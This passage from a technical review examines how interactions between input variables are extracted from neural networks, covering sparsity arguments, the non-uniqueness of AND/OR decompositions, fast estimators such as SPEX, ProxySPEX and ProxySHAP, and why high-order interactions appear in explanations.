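They then kept the 100 largest effects for each input, added a constant and predicted the output on every masked state. The predictions had an R-squared of 0.997, with a variation of 0.002 across models. R-squared is the share of the variation in the outputs that the predictions account for. Here it measures variation around each input's own average, so differences between inputs do not inflate the figure. It still measures only fit, because they chose the effects to match these same outputs. A high R-squared also does not prove that the network needs interactions, because the ten single-variable effects alone would produce one if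 the network were nearly additive.

In earlier work from the group, Ren and colleagues counted only AND interactions in three language models and found averages of about 29 to 51 salient ones out of 1,024, so the sparsity does not depend on including OR interactions. On handwritten digits, enlarging the image regions from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 pixels made no clear difference. Chen and colleagues also tested 15-token sentences with every token as a variable, which removes the fixed background, and the salient interactions still matched the outputs well.

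The number of interactions counted as large depends on the threshold. Ren and colleagues report that interaction strength falls off roughly exponentially below their threshold, and such a curve has no obvious gap between "large" and "negligible" effects. They argue that most interactions below their threshold are truly zero, because a sum of so many outputs would rarely be tiny by coincidence.

### The argument for sparsity

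In 2024, Ren and colleagues tried to prove that a network with a few common properties must have sparse interactions. They assumed three conditions:

- No interaction has more than M variables, where M is smaller than n.
- The average output rises as more variables are unmasked.
- The average output does not fall too fast under masking. If m′ variables remain instead of m, the average is at least (m′/m)^p times as large, where p is a positive constant.

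The last two conditions concern only averages. Let ū(m) be the average output over all states with exactly m unmasked variables, measured from the fully masked output, and let A^(k) be the sum of all AND interactions of order k. Then

ū(m) = Σ_k [C(m, k) / C(n, k)] · A^(k)

where C(n, k) is the number of sets of k variables among n. The fraction in brackets is the chance that a given set of k variables survives when a random m of them stay. With five of ten variables unmasked, a given pair survives in 10/45 of the states and a given set of six in none. The curve of averages therefore fixes the total A^(k) for each order, and if the curve rises gently, these totals cannot be very large.

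The last step is to use the total effect of each order to limit the number of salient interactions. Positive and negative interactions of the same order may cancel, so Ren and colleagues define η^(k) as the share of the absolute effects of order k that remains after cancellation. If each salient interaction has size at least τ, order k has at most |A^(k)| / (τ · |η^(k)|) of them. This bound grows as a power of n, while the number of possible sets doubles with each added variable. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, put the exponent at about 1.9 to 2.2 in practice.

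Ren and colleagues found modest values of p, with averages of 1.11 to 1.18 for the three language models. When p is 1.18, masking half of the variables leaves at least 44% of the average output. The next table compares the average bound with the average number of AND interactions they found among the 1,024 possible.

| Network | Salient interactions found | Theoretical bound |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 28.7 | 197.8 |
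| LLaMA-7B | 50.5 | 293.2 |
| Aquila-7B | 30.1 | 184.2 |
| Small network trained on tabular data | 54.4 | 229.1 |

The bounds are four to seven times the counts but well below 1,024. The counts varied a lot between inputs; for OPT-1.3B, the standard deviation was 52.4, almost twice the average.

The second condition, monotonicity, held for 85% to 90% of the sentences. The others had more salient interactions (43 to 80 on average, compared with 29 to 51), but these were still sparse, so monotonicity is not necessary for sparsity. The selection of sentences was also favourable, because Ren and colleagues discarded those for which the model predicted a word such as "the" and those for which the full input raised the output too little above its value for the fully masked input. One would expect the average output to move most erratically when a network is unsure of its answer.

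They also describe tasks that break the conditions. One is parity, the task of deciding whether a sequence contains an odd or an even number of ones. They trained a small network on ten-digit sequences, and it reached 100% accuracy on its training data with p between 9.9 and 19.7. At 9.9, the condition guarantees only that about 0.1% of the average output remains when half of the digits are masked. Parity also shows how large high-order effects can become. Suppose the output is +1 when an odd number of variables is unmasked, −1 when the number is even, and 0 when all are masked. Every set of k variables then has an interaction of size 2^k − 1. The ten-variable interaction is −1,023, although the output always stays between −1 and 1.

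The 2026 version by Zhang and colleagues has two criteria. The first is monotonicity again. The second, smoothness, limits how much the gain from one more variable can change from one step to the next. If v̄(i) is the average output with i unmasked variables, the criterion is

|v̄(i + 2) − 2 · v̄(i + 1) + v̄(i)| ≤ C/n

for some constant C. The new version needs no cap on the order of interactions. It gives the upper bound

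U = M / (η · ε)

where U is the maximum number of salient interactions and ε is both the tolerance and the threshold. M in this formula is no longer a cap on order. It is the smallest possible sum of the absolute order totals, over AND and OR interactions together, that reproduces the curve of averages within ε. The cancellation factor η is now a single number for the whole input: the sum of the absolute order totals divided by the sum of the absolute individual effects. It is 1 if no effects of the same kind and order cancel, and 0 if they all do.

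Zhang and colleagues measured η in real networks rather than deriving it from the two criteria. In language models, the mean was 0.376 and η exceeded 0.1 for 96.6% of inputs. In image classifiers, the mean was 0.247 and η exceeded 0.1 for 86.9% of inputs. Cancellation is therefore common. At an η of 0.247, about three quarters of the total effect cancels within its order, and the bound is about four times what it would be without cancellation.

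### How far the argument goes

The argument depends on η, because the two criteria on their own do not imply sparsity. For example, if ten variables each add 1 to the output, the average output rises by 1 with each unmasked variable, which is monotonic and smooth. We can then add up to 1,010 AND interactions of orders two to nine, each of size 1, with equal numbers of positive and negative ones at each order. These cancel at each order, so the curve of averages stays the same, but the function now has 1,020 interactions of equal size instead of ten. Only η distinguishes the two cases, falling from 1 to about 0.01.

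Measuring η requires all the individual effects, and anyone who has those can count the large ones directly. The bound therefore explains how gentle masking curves and limited cancellation are related to having few large effects, but it cannot predict that there will be few before the effects are extracted. The measured η also depends on the extraction procedure, which minimises the sum of the absolute effects, the denominator of η, and so favours solutions with little cancellation.

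The definition of M leaves another gap. Because the extracted effects have to match the curve of averages within ε, the sum of their absolute order totals is at least M, but it may be larger. With η defined as in the paper's methods, the formula is a guaranteed upper bound only when the sum equals M. To see how large M usually is, Zhang and colleagues drew 10,000 artificial curves that satisfy the criteria for each setting and reported the 95th percentile of M. This describes typical curves, and a particular network's M could be higher.

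The older theorem has a different weakness for studying high-order interactions, because its first condition assumes that the highest orders are absent. In the comparison with real counts, Ren and colleagues set M to nine for ten variables, so the condition excluded only the interaction of all ten. To support the condition, they show that high-order interactions in the language models were close to zero, but they measured this after removing what they call noise from the outputs, and that removal affects high orders most. An allowance of 2% on every output can change a single-variable AND effect by at most 4% of the average difference between the full and fully masked outputs, and a six-variable effect by up to 128% of it. A trained network normally gives the same output each time for the same masked state, so the "noise" is the part of the outputs that a short list of effects fails to fit,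 and some of it may be real high-order behaviour.

The fitting objective also makes some effects zero for any set of outputs. With ten variables, the method fits 2,046 AND and OR effects to 1,023 outputs (after subtracting the fully masked one). Even if the outputs are random, there is always a solution with the smallest possible total in which at least half of the effects are exactly zero. But independent random outputs would generally still need about 1,000 effects, and a tolerance of 2% would not reduce that number to anywhere near 100. The objective therefore can't fully explain the close fit with 100 effects, which shows that the outputs of these networks have a good deal of structure.

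It is less clear whether training produces this sparsity. An untrained network has random weights but still computes a fairly regular function of its input, so its interactions might also be sparse. Counting salient interactions before and after training, with the same inputs, threshold and tolerance, would test this, but Zhang and colleagues report counts only for trained networks.

The closest evidence comes from Ren, Zhang and colleagues, who extracted interactions from image, text and point-cloud classifiers at several stages, starting before training. In the untrained networks, most of the interaction strength was at medium orders. Independent random outputs would give a similar pattern. For ten variables, the expected total strength of the AND interactions computed from such outputs peaks at order six, where there are 210 sets of variables and each interaction combines 64 outputs. The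 resemblance suggests that untrained networks lack the structure found in trained ones. However, the measurements show only how strength is distributed over orders, after scaling to make the stages comparable, so they do not show whether an untrained network has few or many salient interactions.

### Different splits of the same output

Even if a network's outputs have a short explanation, it may not be the only one. Chen and colleagues show this with a function of five variables that are each 0 or 1:

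f = (x1 and x2 and x3) + (x2 and x3) + (x3 and x4) + (x4 or x5)

One explanation uses the four terms as written: three AND interactions and one OR interaction. Another replaces the last term with the equal expression x4 + x5 − (x4 and x5), which gives six AND interactions. Both match f on every masked state. Here the objective selects the first explanation because its absolute effects sum to 4 instead of 6.

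In other cases, different explanations score equally well on the objective. Suppose two variables each add 1 to the output and do not interact. The table gives two explanations of this function.

| Variables kept | Output | Two single-variable effects of 1 | One OR effect of 1 and one AND effect of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first | 1 | 1 | 1 (OR) |
| second | 1 | 1 | 1 (OR) |
| both | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 (OR) + 1 (AND) |

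Both explanations are exact and contain two effects, with a total of 2. No explanation can have a smaller total, because all effects are active when both variables are present and they must sum to 2. The procedure could therefore report two second-order interactions in a purely additive function. A similar tie occurs for each individual variable, because "all of x1" and "at least one of x1" mean the same thing. The method can label the effect AND or OR, or split it between them, without changing the total.

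Chen and colleagues tested how much this matters in real networks. They fine-tuned the base and large versions of BERT to classify film reviews and extracted interactions from each version twice, using the same sentences but different random starting values for γ. They then compared the two runs' 100 largest AND interactions and, separately, their 100 largest OR interactions.

| Network | Overlap of AND interactions | Overlap of OR interactions |
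|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| BERT-large | 17.8% | 20.9% |

Chen and colleagues summarise this as an overlap of only 21%, the highest of the four figures. Ten variables give 1,024 possible sets, and two random selections of 100 sets would overlap by about 10%, so the AND interactions of BERT-base agreed hardly more than they would by chance. Some of the disagreement is probably about effects too small to matter, because 100 of each kind is more than all the salient interactions in the networks that Zhang and colleagues studied. But in an example from BERT-large, the two runs also gave different lists of the five largest interactions, so small effects don't explain all of the disagreement.

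Chen and colleagues attribute the result to different local minima with similar losses. But the loss is a sum of absolute values of linear functions of γ, so it is convex and every local minimum is global. The two runs must therefore have reached equally good solutions, as in the additive example, or stopped before reaching a minimum. Longer optimisation would fix runs that stopped early, but choosing between equally good solutions requires an extra criterion.

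Chen and colleagues also extract interactions from several networks at once and penalise those that appear in only one. This narrows the choice of split, but they acknowledge that a real network has no known correct split to check the result against. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe AND and OR interactions as one possible representation of what a network computes. When the same interactions recur in other inputs and other networks, they treat this as further evidence that the representation is faithful. That evidence needs careful interpretation, because networks that behave alike can yield different lists of interactions, and a method that rewards agreement can make the lists look more similar than they are.

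## How can interactions be found when there are hundreds of inputs?

The number of network runs needed for exhaustive extraction doubles with each extra variable. Ten variables need 1,024 runs, thirty need about a billion, and a 300-word film review would need about 10^90. Quanshi Zhang's group masks only about ten chosen variables, which limits the number of runs but gives no separate effects for the rest of a long input. Limiting the order of interactions does not reduce the number of runs enough either, since 100 variables contain about 75 million sets of five.

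Faster methods run the network on a sample of masked states and fill in the rest by assuming something about the network's structure. Each method's assumption determines which interactions it can miss.

### Searching for a few large interactions

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, introduced a method that works on inputs of more than 1,000 variables. SPEX assumes that only a few interactions are large and that each of these involves few variables. It looks for them among the Fourier coefficients F(T), which describe the output as

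v(x_S) = Σ_T (−1)^(|S ∩ T|) · F(T)

Here S is the set of unmasked variables, and the sum runs over every set T of variables. Each term is a parity function: it contributes +F(T) when an even number of T's variables are unmasked and −F(T) when the number is odd. Multiplying F(T) by (−2)^|T| gives the Banzhaf interaction index of T. The Harsanyi dividend of a set S is

I(S) = (−2)^|S| · Σ_{T ⊇ S} F(T)

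Fourier coefficients are less sensitive than Harsanyi dividends to small errors in the outputs, because errors tend to cancel in a Fourier coefficient, which is an average over masked states, but accumulate in a dividend. According to Kang and colleagues, this is why the algorithm in *Learning to Understand*, which searches for the dividends directly, fails in practice. Converting Fourier coefficients into dividends partly restores the sensitivity, because it multiplies an error in F(S) by 2^|S|, which is 32 for a set of five inputs.

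SPEX first chooses masks in groups of 256 that follow a random linear pattern. A Fourier transform of each group's 256 outputs gives 256 totals, each the sum of many coefficients that cannot be separated using that pattern alone. If few coefficients are large, many totals contain exactly one large coefficient, but the set of variables it belongs to still has to be identified.

To identify the set, SPEX repeats the group with certain variables flipped in every mask, from masked to unmasked or the reverse. This reverses the sign of F(T) exactly when an odd number of T's variables flip. For T = {3, 7}, flipping variable 3 alone reverses the sign, but flipping both variables does not. The signs from enough flips therefore identify T. Flipping one variable at a time would take n repetitions for n variables. SPEX instead chooses its flips using a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code, and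 needs only about t · log₂(n) repetitions, where t is the number of errors the code can correct.

A decoding algorithm then converts each pattern of signs into a set of variables, even if noise has reversed a few signs. SPEX subtracts each coefficient it finds from the other totals that contain it. Some totals that held two large coefficients now hold one, so SPEX decodes again and repeats these steps until it finds no new coefficients.

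Kang and colleagues used three groups and t = 5. An input of 216 to 466 words then needs 45 flips in addition to the original masks, for a total of 3 × 256 × 46 = 35,328 runs. The table shows their results for DistilBERT, a small language model, on film reviews. They measured R-squared on 10,000 new random masks per review.

| Words in the review | Network runs | Coefficients found (average) | R-squared of SPEX | R-squared of the best method with one score per word |
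|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 16,128–21,504 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 32–63 | 21,504–27,648 | 150 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| 256–511 | 35,328–39,168 | 100 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 1,024–2,047 | about 43,000 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

For reviews of 14 words or fewer, running every masked state takes less computation than SPEX. For long reviews, SPEX clearly improves on single-word scores, but at the greatest lengths it leaves more than a quarter of the variation unexplained. Kang and colleagues stress how few coefficients SPEX needs. But that count includes only the coefficients it found, and R-squared falls as the count falls, so the longer reviews may contain many interactions that SPEX missed.

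Question answering was harder. With a three-billion-parameter Llama model, explanations with interactions had an R-squared of 0.63 for questions with 64 to 127 sentences of context, compared with 0.53 for the best method that gives each sentence one score. For inputs of 256 to 511 words from a reading test that requires counting and arithmetic, the figures were 0.48 and 0.44. Some individual interactions were still informative. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

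### Using smaller interactions to find larger ones

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by also assuming that large interactions contain smaller ones that are also large. To check this assumption, they ran SPEX on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images until R-squared exceeded 0.9, then removed one variable at a time from each of the largest interactions. On average, more than 80% of the remaining sets were also among the largest interactions.

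Part of this hierarchy comes from using Fourier coefficients. The product x1·x2·x3 has a single nonzero Harsanyi dividend but eight nonzero Fourier coefficients, one of size 1/8 for each subset of the three variables. An isolated AND interaction therefore looks like a perfect hierarchy, so the 80% figure does not show that the network's larger AND interactions are built from smaller ones.

Decision trees can exploit the hierarchy. ProxySPEX runs the network on randomly masked inputs and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs. This model sums many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A tree grows by splitting on one variable at a time, so it finds a large interaction most easily when some of its variables already have an effect alone or in smaller groups. ProxySPEX then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest.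 About 200 coefficients were enough for film reviews and captioned images. A final regression on the same network outputs can adjust the coefficients' values.

For n input variables, the number of runs is α · n · log₂(n), with α between 2 and 8 in the main tests. An input of 256 words therefore needs between 4,096 and 16,384 runs. Butler and colleagues tested inputs of 256 to 512 words, 64 to 128 sentences, and 60 to 85 image patches and caption words. ProxySPEX reproduced the outputs about 15–25% better than a linear model with one score per variable. It also has to train the trees, so its speedup was smaller than its reduction in runs, at about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP, a model that matches images to captions.

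The variables can also be components of the model itself. Butler and colleagues treated 96 attention heads in a language model as variables and measured its accuracy on history questions with random heads switched off. After 5,000 such tests, removing the heads that ProxySPEX chose reduced accuracy less than removing those the linear model chose. This suggests that the interactions ProxySPEX found were real enough to predict the effects of removing new combinations of heads.

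### Estimating Shapley and Banzhaf interactions from a stand-in

ProxySPEX computes interactions in the trees that stand in for the network, and these may differ from the network's own interactions. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which adds a correction for this difference. Because the indices are additive, the network's interaction equals the interaction in the stand-in plus the interaction in the stand-in's errors.

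The part that comes from the trees is computed exactly. A masked state reaches a given leaf of a tree only if certain variables are present and certain others are absent, and a short formula gives the interactions for such a condition. Summing these over the leaves gives the Shapley or Banzhaf interaction index of any order, and similar formulas give Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor values. This calculation was up to 10,000 times faster than converting Fourier coefficients, whose number can grow exponentially with the depth of the trees.

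The correction uses the same sample of masked states to estimate the interactions in the errors. For the Shapley interaction index, the variance of such an estimate can grow as n^(k−1) / m, where n is the number of variables, k is the order of the interaction and m is the number of runs. With 100 variables, moving from pairs to triples multiplies the possible variance by 100, so the correction can add more error than it removes. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 variables, or when m is much larger than n^(k−1).

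ProxySHAP was more accurate than ProxySPEX and other leading estimators, often by orders of magnitude, as measured by squared error against exact values on a wide range of tasks. The tests concentrated on second- and third-order interactions. For up to 25 variables, the exact values came from running the model on every masked state. The largest tests had up to 1,776 features, but the models being explained were tree ensembles, which favours a method that fits trees. Among neural networks, the largest test with known exact values had 35 variables.

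The exact interactions are unknown for CLIP with about 60 to 72 image patches and words as inputs. Thies and colleagues estimated Faith-Banzhaf interactions of up to two variables and tested how well these estimates predicted the model's outputs and ranked the inputs by importance. ProxySHAP ranked the inputs better than the earlier methods did. The correction did not improve the results and made the calculation about ten times slower.

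### Tensor networks

A tensor network stores a large table of numbers as a set of small linked tables. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) uses one as the stand-in. A function of n variables that are each present or absent has 2^n coefficients, and the paper's method, TN-SHAP, assumes that small linked tables can closely reproduce all of them.

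The method then gives every variable outside the set of interest the same weight t, instead of making each one present or absent. The output becomes a polynomial in t, and the coefficient of t^s combines all contexts of size s. Evaluating the polynomial at different values of t and solving a linear system recovers the coefficients, and a weighted sum of them gives the Shapley interaction index. An interaction of order k among n variables needs 2^k · (n − k + 1) evaluations of the stand-in, or 396 for one pair among 100 variables.

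The index is exact for the stand-in. If the stand-in's output is within ε of the network's output on every masked state, the error in an interaction of order k is at most 2^k · ε. But nobody can check every masked state when there are many inputs, so ε is unknown. On small tabular datasets, TN-SHAP's results matched full enumeration of the stand-in, which confirms the calculation but doesn't show how well the stand-in fits the network. TN-SHAP was 25 to 1,000 times faster than an established regression method at comparable accuracy.

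*TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses a tensor train, a tensor network arranged in a chain, to compress the calculation that turns outputs into Faith-Shap values, rather than to approximate the network. The result is exact up to any chosen order. This removes a bottleneck in memory and arithmetic, but the method still needs all 2^n outputs for n features, so it is not feasible for hundreds of inputs. Kim and Lee tested it on 8 to 20 features. With 20, the calculation took less than ten seconds once the million or so outputs were available.

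### Large interactions that leave few traces

Parity functions are especially difficult for trees. With a parity function of five variables, the average output is still zero after any four are fixed, so a tree gains nothing until it has split on all five. Butler and colleagues tested randomly weighted sums of ten such functions, each on a random set of five variables, and confirmed that boosted trees perform poorly on them. ProxySHAP has the same weakness when its stand-in consists of trees. Under ProxySHAP's own rule, correcting fifth-order interactions among 100 variables would take far more than 100 million runs.

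SPEX handles this case better, because each parity function has a single Fourier coefficient and the decoder can find it without any smaller interactions. Its weakness is high-order interactions, because the decoding guarantee holds only when the number of variables in the interaction plus the number of wrong signs is at most t. With t = 5, the guarantee does not cover interactions among six or more variables, which Zhou and colleagues call high-order in Go. Raising t to ten would roughly double the number of runs. A tensor network can store parity of any order compactly, as a product of one factor per variable, but the fitting procedure still has to find it.

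An explanation can omit a high-order AND interaction and still have a high R-squared, whereas omitting a parity function gives a low R-squared because parity affects the output on every mask. SPEX and ProxySPEX keep each variable in about half of the masks, so all ten variables of a ten-way interaction are present in only about one mask in 1,024. If this interaction has size 1 and the rest of the output has a variance of 1, leaving the interaction out lowers R-squared by about 0.001. Yet it adds its full effect of 1 to the output for the unmasked input, which is the output the user wants to explain. Even an R-squared of 0.99 on random masks is therefore weak evidence that high-order AND interactions are absent.

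The choice of masks can reduce this problem. ProxySHAP normally makes every number of unmasked variables equally likely, so all ten variables are present in one mask in 11. But its main tests cover only pairs and triples. In the pairwise Shapley interaction index, a ten-way interaction of size 1 would look like 45 weak pairwise interactions of 1/9 each. If a fast method reports such a cluster, exhaustive extraction on those ten variables, with the others masked, would show whether the pairs come from a single ten-way interaction. This would take 1,024 more runs.

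### Networks with limited interactions

Another option is to build a network that cannot have large interactions. A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up their outputs, so the features do not interact. An any-order neural additive model also includes small networks that each receive a group of features T:

F(x) = b + Σ_T f_T(x_T)

where b is a constant. A set of features can have a nonzero Harsanyi dividend only if one of the groups contains the whole set. With 100 features and a small network for every pair, each of the 4,950 small networks has only four masked states. This approach cannot explain an existing network, however, and a model with a low cap may be less accurate if the task depends on larger interactions.

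Even when all the interactions are small and known, some explanations remain hard to compute. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction, meaning that if those features keep their values, no permitted change to the others can alter the predicted class. Without interactions, the number of calls to a verifier, a program that proves properties of neural networks, grows only linearly. They prove that with interactions of some constant order, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as it is for neural networks in general. Under standard assumptions, this means that the number of calls grows exponentially in the worst case, even though each call may itself solve a hard problem. The theorem establishes hardness only for some fixed order, so it does not by itself show that the problem is hard for models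 limited to pairwise interactions.

The difficulty comes from features that belong to several groups. In an example from the paper, one small network receives features 1 and 2, and another receives features 2 and 3. Features 1 and 3 stay fixed, while feature 2 may be 0 or 1. Whenever one network outputs −2, the other outputs 3, so the total is always 1 and the prediction is safe. Adding the worst case of each network would give −4 and make the prediction wrongly appear unsafe.

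Refaeli and colleagues identify two settings in which the number of calls is linear again. In the first, the prediction must hold even under the separate worst cases, a condition they call strong sufficiency. The resulting set always guarantees the prediction, but it may be larger than necessary. In the second, the model is restricted so that linking all features that share a small network produces only groups of bounded size. The method can then treat each group as a unit and find the true minimum. Each call can still be slow, because verifying a neural network is NP-hard.

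They tested both settings on nine tabular datasets, using models limited to pairs and guaranteeing the predictions only for changes within a radius of 0.1 around the input. With the restricted models, their average set was smaller on all nine datasets than those from two methods that remove one feature at a time. On a credit-risk dataset, it contained 21% of the features, compared with 55% and 62% for the other two methods. Under strong sufficiency, the sets were smaller on only four datasets, though the method was faster on eight. On data about bicycle rentals, raising the order of the restricted model from two to four improved its test score from 0.916 to 0.930 and increased the largest permitted group from four features to six. The search for the smallest set succeeded for every input at orders two and three but became much harder at order four.

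## Why do some explanations contain high-order interactions?

A high-order interaction in an explanation may come from the task, from how the network learned it, or from the measurement, and its size doesn't show which. For example, an effect of −1 among six image patches could mean that the network uses all six together, or that any one of them is enough.

### Tasks that need every variable

Parity is the extreme case. Let the output be 1 when an odd number of variables is unmasked and 0 when the number is even. Masking any one variable changes the answer, so someone who knows nine of the ten variables can only guess. A set S of k variables has the Harsanyi dividend

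I(S) = (−2)^(k − 1)

This follows from writing the output for a set T of unmasked variables as 1/2 − (−1)^|T| / 2 and substituting it into the formula for I(S). The constant 1/2 cancels because the formula has equally many plus and minus signs. The sign of the second part alternates with the size of T, as the signs in the formula do, so all 2^k terms have the same sign and add up. With ten variables, the interaction of all ten is −512.

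OR interactions cannot remove this effect. If each variable is coded as 1 when present and 0 when masked, parity is a polynomial in which the product of all ten variables has a coefficient of −512. Only AND and OR interactions among all ten variables contain that product, each with a coefficient of 1 or −1. The sizes of the tenth-order AND and OR effects must therefore add up to at least 512, however the extraction divides the output between them.

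The size of the effect depends on the baseline value. If each digit is +1 or −1 and masking sets it to 0, the network can compute parity by multiplying the ten digits. Its output is then 0 unless all ten are present, so the explanation is a single tenth-order interaction of size 1. A password check has the same form, because it succeeds only if every character is right.

### Simple rules that look complicated

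Like parity, an OR function, such as the sky detector that needs only one blue patch, produces interactions of every order when an explanation allows only AND terms. The table shows these interactions for three variables, where the output is 1 if at least one variable is unmasked and 0 otherwise.

| Set | Calculation | I |
|---|---|---|
| Each single variable | 1 − 0 | +1 |
| Each pair | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 | −1 |
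| All three | 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 0 | +1 |

The seven effects add up to 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, the correct output. Their signs alternate with the size of the set. The formula would give zero if every output in it were 1, but the fully masked output is 0, which removes a term whose sign depends on whether the set's size is odd or even. With ten variables, 386 of these effects involve six or more variables, although a single OR interaction could represent the whole function.

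That OR interaction still has order ten, but removing it requires masking all ten variables. Masking any one variable removes an AND interaction of the same order, so a count of high-order interactions that pools the two kinds mixes fragile patterns with redundant ones.

Some rules that are easy to state have no short description in either form. If the output is 1 when at least five of ten variables are present, the Harsanyi dividend of all ten is −126. By the same argument as for parity, the tenth-order AND and OR effects must have a combined size of at least 126. A person would call this rule a vote, and it gives no special role to the combination of all ten variables.

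The output scale can also create high-order interactions. If the log odds start at 0 and two words each add 2, the words interact only after the log odds are converted to probabilities. With more such words, the conversion also creates an effect of +0.19 for each triple and −0.12 for each set of four. Ten such words form 120 triples and 210 sets of four, although the words do not interact before the final conversion. These effects arise because the probability curve flattens as it approaches 1. This is a form of saturation, which can also arise inside a network when its training data are unbalanced.

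Order also depends on the size of the input variables. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares a small ball with a large one. People recognise both equally easily, but a network that works on pixels has to check that many more pixels share a colour in the large ball, so the paper classifies the large ball as a high-order concept. If the researchers masked patches and a single patch covered the whole ball, the same check would have order one.

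### Errors that grow with order

Even a network without high-order interactions can appear to have them if its measured outputs contain errors. An interaction of order k is computed by adding and subtracting 2^k masked outputs. If the errors in these outputs are independent, with mean zero and variance s², their variances add, so the error in the interaction has variance 2^k · s². Its standard deviation is 2s for an interaction between two variables and 32s for one between ten. Ren and colleagues prove this as a lemma in their work on training dynamics.

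In an invented example, ten variables have no true interactions, each output has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02, and an interaction counts as salient if it crosses a threshold of 0.2. Practically no pair would cross the threshold. On average, about 121 of the 386 sets of six or more variables would cross it, compared with about 22 of the 637 smaller sets. The explanation would consist mostly of high-order interactions produced entirely by error.

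The size of the combined error depends heavily on the independence assumption. An error that shifts every output by the same amount cancels completely, and one that is a sum of separate contributions from each variable cancels at every order above one. But errors whose signs alternate with the number of unmasked variables all add up, so the error at order ten can reach 1,024s instead of the 32s that independent errors give. Independence is a reasonable assumption when masking means averaging over random baseline values and each masked state gets its own draws, but a poor one when the network returns exactly the same output every time.

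Ren and colleagues also treat the errors in different interactions as independent, to simplify their proof. That cannot be exactly right, because interactions for overlapping sets are computed from some of the same outputs. The triple {a, b, c} and the pair {a, b} share four outputs, so an error in one of them can produce a cluster of false interactions.

### Noise in the input

Several papers from Zhang's group test something different: whether an interaction keeps its value when the input changes slightly. In 2023, Liu, Deng and colleagues, in *Towards the Difficulty for a Deep Neural Network to Learn Concepts*, derived a formula for a simple case. They place every variable at the same distance τ from its baseline value and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. They then expand the interaction as a Taylor series, whose simplest term is a product with one factor, 1 +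 (noise / τ), for each variable. Each factor has a mean of 1 and a mean square of 1 + (σ/τ)². Because the factors are independent, the mean squares multiply, and the variance of a product of k factors is

(1 + (σ/τ)²)^k − 1

Liu and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, but its rate depends on the noise. If σ is a tenth of τ, the variance rises from 0.02 for two variables to 0.10 for ten, which is close to proportional growth, and the standard deviation rises from 14% of the effect to 32%. If σ equals τ, the variance rises from 3 to 1,023. The formula also covers only one term of the series. To extend it to whole interactions, Liu and colleagues treat the coefficients of the other terms as having no regular pattern, while Zhou and colleagues argue that the terms are roughly positively correlated. Neither argument proves that the extension holds for real networks.

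Liu and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the training inputs of image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG-11 and two ResNets) and of small networks for census and television-news data. They found that the variance of interactions grew roughly exponentially with their order, while the interactions' average size fell relative to their standard deviation. Zhou and colleagues found the same growth in variance. They also tested adversarial perturbations, which are small changes computed to make a network fail. At higher orders, a larger share of salient interactions changed sign, so that an interaction that had supported the correct class now counted against it.

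Averages over all sets of a given order include many negligible effects, so Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, looked only at salient interactions. They trained a linear classifier on the features of an intermediate layer, extracted interactions from its output, and divided the mean of each salient interaction by its standard deviation under noise of the same size. This ratio fell as order increased, for both AND and OR interactions.

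High-order interactions are thus unstable in practice, but an unstable interaction can still be real. A real password check on ten noisy characters would be unstable too, since an error in any character affects the product. Instability also doesn't show that the network combines many variables. If input noise makes the masked outputs vary partly independently, high-order interactions will vary more because of the factor of 2^k alone, even in a network that has none. One way to check is to measure how much the outputs themselves vary, then compare the measured growth with the doubling per order that independent output errors would give.

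### Networks that favour small and large contexts

Training may also favour some kinds of interaction over others. Huiqi Deng and colleagues first reported such a preference in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*. They measured I^(m)(i, j), the joint effect of a pair of variables averaged over contexts in which exactly m other variables are unmasked. They then averaged its absolute value over pairs and inputs. On average, pairs interacted strongly when less than about 10% or more than about 90% of the other variables were unmasked, and weakly when about half were.

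An image of 16 × 16 patches has too many contexts to run them all, so the researchers sampled 50 images, 200 pairs of nearby patches per image, and 100 contexts for each pair and context size. The first study covered image classifiers and small networks for tabular data. Its December 2025 extension, *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, adds five vision transformers, five point-cloud networks and four language models, including BERT. All of them had the U-shaped curve, which appeared by about the tenth pass through the training data and remained until the end of training.

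Deng and colleagues explain the curve by the number of possible contexts. Each training step changes the weights, and they split this change into one part for each pair and context size. The part for I^(m)(i, j) is an average over all contexts of size m. If the contexts pull the weights in unrelated directions, their contributions largely cancel, and the more contexts there are, the less remains. Twelve variables leave ten for the context of a pair, so there is one context of size zero, one of size ten, and 252 of size five. The strength of learning is proportional to

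(n − m − 1) / √C(n − 2, m)

where C(n − 2, m) is the number of contexts. The numerator comes from the weight of each context size when the output is written as a sum of pairwise interactions. For twelve variables, the strength at size five is 3.4% of the strength at size zero. At size ten it recovers only to 9.1%, so the theoretical U is lopsided.

The proof assumes that the contributions average zero over pairs and contexts and that different contexts are independent. Independence is hard to accept because two contexts of the same size usually share many variables. If a pair's joint effect is the same in every context, as with x1·x2, the contributions don't cancel. With 256 patches, the formula also puts the middle of the curve more than 30 orders of magnitude below its ends, too low for 100 sampled contexts to detect. To fit the measured curves, Deng and colleagues replace n with a much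 smaller number, arguing that networks' features are redundant. The close fit between theory and measurement therefore depends partly on that choice.

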